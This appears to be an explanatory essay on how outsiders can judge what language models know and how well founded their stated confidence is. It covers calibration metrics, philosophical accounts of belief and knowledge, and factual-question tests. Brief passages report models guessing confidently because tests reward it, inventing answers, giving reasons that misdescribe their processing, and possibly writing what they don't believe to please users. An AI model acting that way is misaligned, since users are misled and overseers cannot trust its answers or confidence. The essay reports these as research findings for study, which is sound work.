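# How to tell what an AI model knows and how well founded its confidence is when its training data is undisclosed

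## The terms, and what outsiders cannot see

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, which they learn to do from very large collections of writing. People who use or study them often say that a model "knows" a fact, "believes" a claim or is "80% sure" of an answer. These words come from ordinary talk about people, and such claims are hard to check when they are about a model. Most developers do not publish their models' training text, and researchers who can look inside the network find long lists of numbers that they still have to interpret.

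Suppose a user asks a chatbot when two minor principalities signed a forgotten boundary treaty. It correctly answers "14 March 1687" and says it is 90% sure. The user cannot tell from this reply how the model got the date. It may have reproduced the date from its training text, inferred it from other facts, such as which envoy held office that spring, or made a lucky guess. The question may also come from a published test whose answer key was in the training text, in which case the right answer is poor evidence that the model knows much else about the period.

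All four are real possibilities. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model recalls directly from facts that it recalls only after "thinking", that is, after writing out intermediate steps. It also reports facts that a model gets right with thinking although the tests show no sign that it stores them. The paper suggests that the model might have reached these by inference or educated guessing, or that the tests might have missed a stored fact. Guessing is easy to provoke. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. If one of these guesses had been right by chance, a user who asked only once could not have told that it was a guess. *Are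 Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, widely available online, but adds that this does not prove that a model memorised them.

A belief here is a state of treating a claim as true that shapes what a system says and does. Philosophers dispute whether models have such states. Credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, so when the chatbot says "90%", it is at best reporting a credence of 0.9. Knowledge requires at least a true belief, and most accounts also require the belief to be well founded and not true by luck. On those accounts, the lucky guess about the treaty's date is not knowledge.

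### How a language model produces text

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words; a twelve-word German title in the same book breaks into 27 tokens. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Who directed Fight Club?", for which the model might first produce "David" and then, from the question plus "David", produce "Fincher".

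The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the text before it. A long answer can therefore have a tiny probability even if every token in it was likely. Keeling and Street calculate, for example, that fifty words at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, not whether a claim is true. If many web pages repeat the same wrong year for the treaty, the wrong year may well get the higher probability. The program generated the "90%" in the chatbot's reply as text, just as it generated the date, so the figure need not match the probability that the network gave to "14 March 1687".

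A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of token. A University of Washington lecture gives the definition. If *s(w)* is the network's raw score for token *w*, then at temperature *T* the program samples from

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the network's probabilities as they are. Lower values sharpen them, and near 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose each year is a single token and the network gives 1687 a probability of 0.6, 1678 a probability of 0.3 and 1768 a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of 1687 rises to 0.78; at a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.47. Anyone who asks the same network the question a hundred times and counts the answers will therefore get quite different impressions of how confident the model is, depending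 on the temperature.

Developers train these networks in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across billions of words, and an algorithm adjusts it after each error. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no special training to answer questions or be helpful. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses from which a person or another model has chosen one. Reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Post-training is the usual name for these later stages, and nearly every chatbot the public uses is a post-trained model.

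The distinction matters for confidence because pretraining pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the training text, whereas post-training pulls them towards whatever earned a reward. Kalai and colleagues point out that most popular tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Tuning a model to do well on such tests therefore favours a confident guess, such as a specific date, over "I don't know".

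A model stores what it retains from training in its weights, the adjustable numbers of the network. (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which are its weights and a smaller set of similar numbers.) A prompt changes the text the network is working on and the internal activity that text sets off, but not the weights. The same is true of a web search, because the program adds the search results to that text. So when a chatbot looks up a treaty and copies its date, it shows that it can find the date in a text, but its weights may contain nothing about the treaty.

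Researchers who control the prompt can test whether an answer comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) asks for capital cities while supplying a wrong one in the prompt. It counts an answer as memorised if it favours the true capital and as taken from the context if it favours the wrong city. The user of a commercial chatbot controls only part of the prompt. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what else may surround the model: a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's words), web search, filters, and stored information about the user. According to the paper, outsiders have no reliable way to separate the model's contribution from the rest. The treaty date might come from a search result, and the "90%" from a hidden instruction to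 state a confidence.

### What outsiders cannot see

An outsider usually lacks the training text, the details of post-training, and the meaning of the network's internal activity.

With the training text in hand, someone could search for the treaty and see whether the date occurs, how often, and whether it appears next to a test question. Frequency matters for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which have no pattern a network could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model whose probabilities fit its training text should get such facts wrong at least about as often as the share of them that appear exactly once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Making this prediction requires access to the text, which few developers share. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) lists training data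 among the matters on which companies are most opaque. Exceptions include *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of models whose training datasets are all public.

For post-training, the undisclosed details include choices as well as text: which responses the raters preferred, what earned a reward, and whether anyone trained the model to state confidence in numbers. Two models with the same weights after pretraining could end up expressing confidence quite differently. Without those details, an outsider who reads "90%" cannot tell whether the number reflects anything about the treaty or is just wording that raters liked.

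Access to a model's internal activity depends on how the developer releases it. A closed model takes in text and returns text. Some providers also return the probabilities of the model's answer, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives users access to its internal states or to the probability of an answer they choose. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, run it, and record its full output probabilities and internal activity.

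Developers of open-weight models generally release neither the training code nor the datasets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example of a model with open weights but closed information about training. Researchers often lack the procedures for training on human feedback too, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025). Outsiders can therefore examine an open-weight model's activity, but generally without the training history that would help to explain it.

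Researchers also have to interpret a record of the activity. The numbers may contain a pattern that corresponds to "this date is right", but a researcher has to find it and then show that it doesn't correspond to something else, such as "this sounds like an encyclopedia". Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question how well existing methods of this kind detect whether a model stores a fact, which is one reason they rely on a model's answers instead.

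### Calibration and discrimination

An outsider can always collect many answers, note the confidence given with each, and check how many were right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a set of answers. The term therefore doesn't apply to a single answer such as the treaty date. They also insist that anyone who reports calibration should say which signal was tested, since a model may be well calibrated in its output probabilities and badly calibrated in the confidence it states, or the reverse.

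Expected calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

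$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the confidence values are. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

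Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the calibration error is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 25, or 0.25 per question. The table compares this model with two others that have the same accuracy.

| Confidence given | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
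|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every question | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% on half, 45% on half | 95% and 45%, so 70% overall | 0 | about 0.15 | about 0.80 |

The model that gives 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a constant forecast equal to overall accuracy can push the calibration error towards zero. A user would want the model in the last row, because its confidence separates the half of its answers that are nearly always right from the half that need checking. Calibration error cannot distinguish those two models, but the Brier score can. At this accuracy, any constant forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.21, and a constant confidence of 90% adds 0.04, the square of the 0.20 gap between confidence and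 accuracy. Sorting the questions into a strong half and a weak half lowers the 0.21 by about 0.06.

Calibration error also depends on the bins. A model could assign 95% confidence to half the questions and get 45% of them right, then assign 45% confidence to the other half and get 95% of them right. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the error is 0. With ten bins, the error is 0.50. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and notes that the result is sensitive to that choice.

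They prefer the Brier score, where lower is better, as their main measure. It is a "proper scoring rule", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the chance it really assigns to being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting either 90% or 50% gives 0.25.

The Brier score also has a weakness, because it mixes calibration with the difficulty of the questions. A model that picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate. That is a better score than the one for the calibrated model in the table, which reports 70% confidence throughout and gets 70 of its 100 questions right. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with what a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject would score on the same questions.

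## Philosophical arguments about whether models believe and know

Calibration and discrimination compare a model's confidence with whether its answers are right, but they don't establish whether the model believes anything. A table of past rainfall can supply well-calibrated forecasts for every day of the year, but nobody would say the table believes it will rain on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what a believer has that the table lacks.

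### What belief requires

Representationalists hold that believing the two principalities signed their treaty in 1687 means having an internal state that represents this and functions as a belief, for instance by combining with other states to guide reasoning and action. Dispositionalists look at what the believer tends to say and do, such as writing 1687 in an essay, correcting a friend who writes 1678, or asking the archivist for the papers of the right year. Interpretationists credit a system with a belief if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing the belief is the best way to explain or predict that behaviour. Experiments can test how well such predictions turn out.

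Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone who believes a treaty dates from 1687 will write 1687 if she wants to inform her reader and some other year if she wants to mislead him. Her words therefore reveal her belief only to someone who has a view about her aims. This makes language models hard to interpret, because their aims are as disputed as their beliefs.

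Some computer scientists use a less demanding definition of belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses the word in a "maximally bland" sense, in which an entity with beliefs must respond to new information, categorise new beliefs as they develop and show some logical consistency.

### The case that models have beliefs

The quickest argument that models have beliefs is that they know things, and whoever knows something also believes it. Many models correctly name the capital of France, so people naturally take them to know it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out this argument but warns against confusing what a model knows with what people can learn by using it. People can learn a great deal from an encyclopedia, for example, even though it knows nothing. The argument therefore needs support from facts about the network.

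Goldstein and Levinstein look for that support in internal representations. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A representing state must carry information about the world and affect what the system does. Reasoning with such states must follow familiar patterns, and the relations among the states must mirror the relations among the things they represent. Some selective process must also have shaped the states for this role.

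Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activity carries information about the board. Because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses, the researchers also edited the activity as if a square had changed, and the network's predicted moves changed as expected. They also left a quarter of the space of possible games out of the training data. The network did equally well on games from that quarter, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised games.

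For the condition on structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick with GPT-3, an early model. After seeing examples of positions to the north and east on a small grid, the model could correctly label positions to the south and west. Training is the selective process, since it keeps whatever weights reduce prediction errors. However, Lin and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that this may make its behaviour look less psychological.

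Representation is also not enough for belief. A person who imagines a treaty of 1687, or hopes to discover one, represents it without believing that it exists. A belief has to guide action in a reasonably stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether anything in a language model does so. As evidence in favour, they describe coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps, breaking a goal into parts, testing the result and trying again when a plan fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user. The evidence against is that the user sets the agent's goals and each session typically starts with no memory of the last.

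Small changes in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour a great deal, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the case that models have beliefs. Suppose a chatbot answers 1687 when one user asks when a border treaty was signed, but 1678 when another asks what year the two states settled their border. It is hard to say which date the chatbot believes. Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that sometimes leads it to write what it doesn't believe. On the second reply, any inconvenient answer can count as insincere, so an outsider can learn much less about the model's beliefs from its answers, and the case for belief has to rest on evidence from inside the network.

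### The reply that models only imitate text

Deflationists hold that talk of belief is misplaced because a model merely continues text in ways its training made likely. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argued that the bare network has no notion of truth or falsehood because it cannot use these concepts in anything like the way people do. He allowed that it makes sense to ask whether the whole system built around the network has beliefs.

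One answer is that a network rewarded for predicting text might still track the truth, because doing so helps it predict. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this with evolution, in which natural selection favours reproduction rather than truth, yet humans track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next words are easier to predict with some internal grasp of physics. A model could therefore both imitate text and have beliefs, though this doesn't show that any model does have beliefs.

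In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that to make belief superfluous, a deflationist must show that "it predicts the next token" competes with "it believes the date is 1687" and is the better explanation of a chatbot's answer. The two may not compete, since most people accept that neurons and beliefs can both explain the same human action. The token explanation is also uninformative, because it fits any output after the fact and so doesn't help predict which dates the chatbot will get right.

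They grant that some debunking explanations work. Training text contains many descriptions of conscious experience, which plausibly explains in full why models produce such descriptions. A similar explanation seems to apply to a stated confidence of "90%", since people often write down how sure they are. Keeling and Street set aside models' reports of their own credences for a similar reason, although they leave open that such reports might count as evidence in the right circumstances.

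Deflationists also argue that a model that solves a problem but fails on a slightly altered version may never have had the ability it seemed to show. But failures can have other causes. Grzankowski and colleagues mention models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". The network may receive the word as three tokens rather than as separate letters, in which case the mistake has more to do with its input than with its reasoning. When a model succeeds, a critic who suspects that it memorised the answer can rarely prove it without the training data. Testing the model on newly written questions avoids this problem, though it is unclear how far a question must differ from the training text to count as new.

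Another objection is that a network trained only on text has no contact with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that it has indirect contact. When a treaty is signed, for example, people write about it, and their writing shapes the network's weights. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan qualifies his earlier warning about the word "belief". He notes that nobody can ask a simple text-only chatbot whether the pot is full of water, but that the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain vision, web access and the ability to run code. Many current chatbots have all of these, so his original warning applies more to the network alone than to the products people use.

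The deflationary arguments therefore give no general reason to deny that models have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the everyday habit of attributing beliefs to chatbots is a reasonable starting point that further evidence could overturn. They limit this conclusion to states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as beliefs and desires, and urge more caution about consciousness.

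### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they generally mean it literally. They reject the reading that the statement is shorthand for the probability of a token, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and much else, not just in claims about which token comes next. They also reject the reading that the 75% is simply a useful number extracted from the model, whatever lies behind it. That reading would suit an engineer who only wants warnings that match the error rate, but not researchers who want honest models and worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Their worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own that the number could match or miss.

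Researchers can mean it when they write that models have credences and still be wrong. Whether models have them depends partly on what a credence is. Economists often treat it as a number that a theorist derives from choices. For example, someone who will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the treaty dates from 1687 has a credence of 0.9 in that date. Keeling and Street think researchers mean something stronger, a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour and is of the same kind in models as in people. If researchers meant the economists' notion, they would offer consistent choices as evidence rather than stated confidence or counts of repeated answers.

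The most promising argument for credences in this stronger sense is that they would explain what models can do. For example, degrees of confidence about the layout of a simulated space might best explain how a model can move through it by giving text commands and afterwards describe it. Keeling and Street consider this inference premature, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same success. Probes add some support, since they can predict from a network's activity, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. But the information they use could in principle come from desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, rather than from beliefs. And a state that marks a claim as true or false need not have the degrees that a credence has. Keeling and Street therefore call the existence of credences plausible but unproven. They also doubt that current methods,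 such as sampling many answers, would measure credences reliably even if models have them.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what conditions a state inside a network must meet to count as a belief. They look inside the network because the usual ways of learning what people believe don't carry over to models. An experimenter can offer a person bets, or pay her according to her Brier score, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers with access to a network can read and alter every number in it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

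A representation is accurate if it marks mostly true claims as true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. One that marked "Paris is in France" and similar sentences as false half the time would fail this condition, which matters because beliefs are worth attributing only if they help explain why the model does so well. But what a model ought to believe depends on its training data. An outsider can safely assume that the data covered capital cities well enough. She cannot assume this about the treaty, so she cannot tell whether a wrong marking there counts against the representation or just reflects training data that lacked the fact.

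A representation is coherent if it marks a claim as true or false regardless of wording, gives the claim's denial the opposite mark, and the same method also works on combinations of claims. It would fail if it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it is and that it isn't.

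Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. A representation fails this condition if researchers can use it to find which of two numbers the model treats as larger, but the same method gives nonsense for the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein present the condition as partly practical. A network might track the truth differently for each subject, but then researchers could not discover its beliefs about a subject they had not already studied.

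The use condition requires the network to draw on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model still recommends the umbrella, that is evidence that it wasn't using the state as a belief.

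No condition is enough alone, because other properties resemble truth. On a test made up of settled facts, "most Westerners believe this" applies to nearly the same sentences as "this is true", so a representation of popular opinion could appear accurate and fairly coherent. In experiments, some probes that looked accurate failed on sentences containing the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a representation that meets all four conditions, and think it would be much less helpful to speak of belief if none does. An interpretationist could disagree, because on that view behaviour can establish belief regardless of the model's internal representations.

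### Definitions of knowledge

A belief could meet all four conditions and still not be knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what a language model would have to do to meet each one.

They first define knowledge as a strict form of true belief. To know a claim, the model must give it high confidence relative to the alternatives, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it. They tested this definition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have hair or fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so by this definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals.

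The verdict changes if knowledge is justified true belief. When asked to explain step by step, the model listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals and noted that they lack some typical mammalian features. Fierro and colleagues accept this as a justification if the steps are correct. The philosopher Edmund Gettier raised a well-known objection to the definition itself. In one example, John sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep. A sheep is standing out of his sight, so his belief that the field contains a sheep is true, and he has a reason for it. Most people would still say that he was lucky and didn't know.

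A definition in terms of intellectual virtue is meant to exclude such luck by requiring that the belief be true and that the believer reached it by aiming at the truth. For a model, Fierro and colleagues require that truthfulness alone cause the belief, and they admit that how to test for this is an open question. On a more practical definition, a true belief is knowledge if it leads to mostly correct predictions about relevant matters. The model has knowledge by this definition in the platypus case, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

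The remaining definition treats knowledge as basic rather than as belief plus something else. In Fierro and colleagues' version for models, a model knows a claim when the claim is in its "knowledge bank". On the simplest reading, the bank contains whatever the model writes, so every confident error would count as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues recommend other definitions.

The strict form of true belief requires too much, because hardly anyone believes everything that follows from what they believe. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say, if asked quickly, that mammals don't lay eggs. The model's contradiction about platypuses is therefore weak evidence that it lacks knowledge in the everyday sense.

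In 2024, Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. The definition of knowledge in terms of virtue was the most popular overall, and 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. Justified true belief drew agreement from 47% and 57% respectively. When asked whether the language models of the time knew anything, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes, while 31% of the computer scientists answered no and 34% yes. Both definitions require more than a true answer, and that extra requirement is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

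### What could count as grounds

Suppose the chatbot's date for the treaty, 14 March 1687, is correct, but the chatbot learned it from a single web page. A hobbyist had made up the dates of dozens of treaties for that page and got this one right by luck. On most accounts of knowledge, the chatbot doesn't know the date, because its belief is not well founded. An outsider who sees only the correct answer might try to find that out in several ways.

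She could ask the chatbot for its reasons. It might reply that the original treaty, with the date on it, is in a state archive. She can confirm the date at the archive, but she still won't know how the chatbot got it. The reason it gave may have played no part in producing the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work showing that people can easily justify a model's decisions in ways that misdescribe how the model reached them. If she had the training text, she could at least find out that the date appeared only on the hobbyist's page. If the chatbot instead derives the date from other facts, such as an envoy's term of office, she can check the derivation, but she faces the same question about where it got those facts.

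Reliabilists instead hold that a belief is well founded if the process that formed it mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. The outsider can measure a model's average reliability over many questions, but that average may be far from the reliability of the process behind a particular answer. Suppose she asks for 1,000 treaty dates and finds that 90% of the answers are right. Unknown to her, the network learned 900 of the dates from a good encyclopedia and gets 99% of those right. It learned the other 100 from the hobbyist and gets 10% of those right. That makes 891 + 10 = 901 correct answers, or about 90%. The date she cares about came from the hobbyist, so the relevant figure is 10%. Without the training text, she can't sort the questions by source, and she can't tell from the total that she needs to.

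She could also try to judge the source itself. Fierro and colleagues propose a test for the virtue-based definition of knowledge, in which researchers trace the answer to training text that contains it and then show that the model distinguishes reliable text from unreliable text. She can't trace the answer if the training data is undisclosed. She can still test whether the model tells encyclopedia entries from hoaxes, but this won't reveal which kind of text the model learned the date from. If the source is instead a document in the prompt or a search result she can see, she can judge its quality herself and only has to show that the model took the answer from it.

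These difficulties help to explain why Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy rather than reasonableness as a condition for belief. Checking whether a model's answers are true is much easier than working out which falsehoods it should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. Accuracy is a sensible condition for measuring belief, but it doesn't distinguish knowledge from a lucky true belief. Without the training text, an outsider can usually support only the claim that a model gives mostly true answers to questions of a certain kind. Publishing the text would help a great deal, but if the date appeared on forty pages, someone would still have to show which of them had shaped the answer.

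### Who holds the belief

People who say that "the model" believes something may mean different things by "the model". *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys the candidates, drawing on 2025 work by the philosopher David Chalmers and by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The most obvious candidate is the network as defined by its architecture and weights. In Beckmann and Butlin's account, Chalmers rejects it partly because it is an abstract object that stays the same while a conversation develops, and partly because it behaves very differently in different settings. Goldstein and Lederman, who start from interpretationism, also reject the network as a whole. They look for something whose behaviour a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires would predict.

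The hardware is also a poor candidate for the believer. A data centre in New York may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the network as it runs in one conversation, whatever machines it runs on. But some services switch models partway through a conversation. To account for this, Chalmers identifies the believer with the thread, which is the series of instances that carry on the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin keep to the virtual instance and accept that a conversation that changes models may involve more than one mind.

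Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all of these candidates. He argues that little connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also carries forward internal results from every earlier token, through a mechanism called attention. They calculate that Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links when it predicts the token after the 101st (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions). Much more than the transcript therefore passes from one step to the next, but counting links can't settle the philosophical question of whether this is the kind of connection that makes a lasting believer.

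The believer might also be the character that the model portrays. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) proposes that simple chatbots, even if they have no literal beliefs, role-play an entity that has them. Playing a role can require a model to represent false beliefs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a text that begins to list the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text plausibly, a model must predict what else a person with that belief would think. A researcher who finds the belief represented inside the model has found the imagined author's belief, which the model does not necessarily share.

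Post-training gives most chatbots a default character, the helpful assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin take such characters seriously as candidates. They cite experiments in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, took on a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. They end with three leading candidates: the virtual instance and two that involve the character, one at the level of the single conversation and the other at the level of the model.

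Whether the believer is the network or the virtual instance affects what the evidence is about. If a user writes that historians have redated the treaty to 1688, the chatbot may use 1688 for the rest of the conversation. The virtual instance has then changed its view, but the weights have not changed, and the next user will again get 1687. Calibration has a similar problem because researchers usually collect answers from thousands of separate conversations. If the believer is the network, the result describes how well one believer's confidence matches its accuracy. If each conversation is its own believer, the result pools thousands of believers, most of which answered only one question.

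## Tests that ask factual questions

The most direct way to find out what a model knows is to ask it questions whose answers people have already checked. An outsider can do this without seeing the training text or the inside of the network, but interpreting the answers is hard.

### What a right answer shows

Suppose a researcher switches off web search, asks a chatbot for the date of a treaty and gets the correct answer, "14 March 1687". This shows that the model can produce the date in reply to her wording without looking it up, but she still can't tell whether it guessed, whether another wording would have worked, or whether the model can do anything else with the date. She also can't rule out contamination, meaning that her question and its answer were in the training text.

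The chance of a lucky guess depends on the form of the question. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of multiple-choice questions and picks at random among *m* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 70%. The score doesn't show which of the right answers were lucky guesses. If the researcher asks for a day and month without offering options, a blind guess is right about once in 365 tries. But models seldom guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options gets half of its guesses right, so its score reflects partial knowledge as well as luck.

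For LAMA, an early open-answer test from 2019, Petroni and colleagues turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a model ranked the correct word first. Others later got more right answers from the same models just by rewording the sentences, so a low score on one wording sets only a lower limit on what a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall some facts only after writing out intermediate steps, so a test that doesn't allow those steps can also underestimate what a model has stored.

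### Checks on a right answer

The simplest check is to reword the question. A model that answers 1687 to all ten wordings of a question has done more than memorise one sentence, though it may have memorised several. If it answers 1687 six times and 1678 four times, the researcher must decide whether to count the fact as known. Accepting a correct answer to any wording will produce a much higher total than requiring all ten, so a reported score is hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

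She can also reverse the question and ask which two states signed a boundary treaty on 14 March 1687. A network learns to predict what comes next, so a text that names the states before the date trains it to get from the states to the date, but not the reverse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements in one order often failed when asked for the same fact in the other. Similarly, many people who know a poem by heart can't say which line comes before a given one. Failing the reversed question is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the fact.

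Follow-up questions show whether the model can use the date. If the principalities signed in March 1687, an envoy appointed that June cannot have negotiated the treaty. A model that only reproduces the date as a string of words may get this wrong. Follow-ups work best when nobody is likely to have written them down, because a model could have memorised the answer to an obvious one, such as the year of the treaty's 300th anniversary. One contradiction doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, as the case of the egg-laying platypus showed.

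Questions about invented things are particularly useful to researchers who can't see the training data. If a researcher makes up a treaty between two fictional principalities, no training text gives its date, so she knows the model should answer that it knows of no such treaty. If it supplies dates for 30 of 100 such treaties, she has good reason to doubt its dates for obscure real ones. The names have to be plausible, or the model might pass just because they sound made up.

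Chatbots can also invent answers about real but obscure things. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and none said it didn't know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain.

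### AA-Omniscience

Running all these checks on every fact takes a lot of work. Large tests can instead use open-ended questions and a scoring rule that discourages guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) did this in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. One question is which type of error JavaScript produces when a program applies the delete operator to "super.prop".

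The models had no web search. Their instructions were to give just the answer, and to make clear if they didn't know it, since that was better than getting it wrong. Another model then graded each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the heating value of coal coke, for example, 24.8 would be correct, 25 partly correct and 28.0 incorrect. Under the grader's instructions, if a model replies that it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the answer counts as not attempted even though Ginet is right, so the test gives no credit for weakly held beliefs.

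Jackson and colleagues report two main measures besides accuracy. With *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* questions not attempted, they are

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

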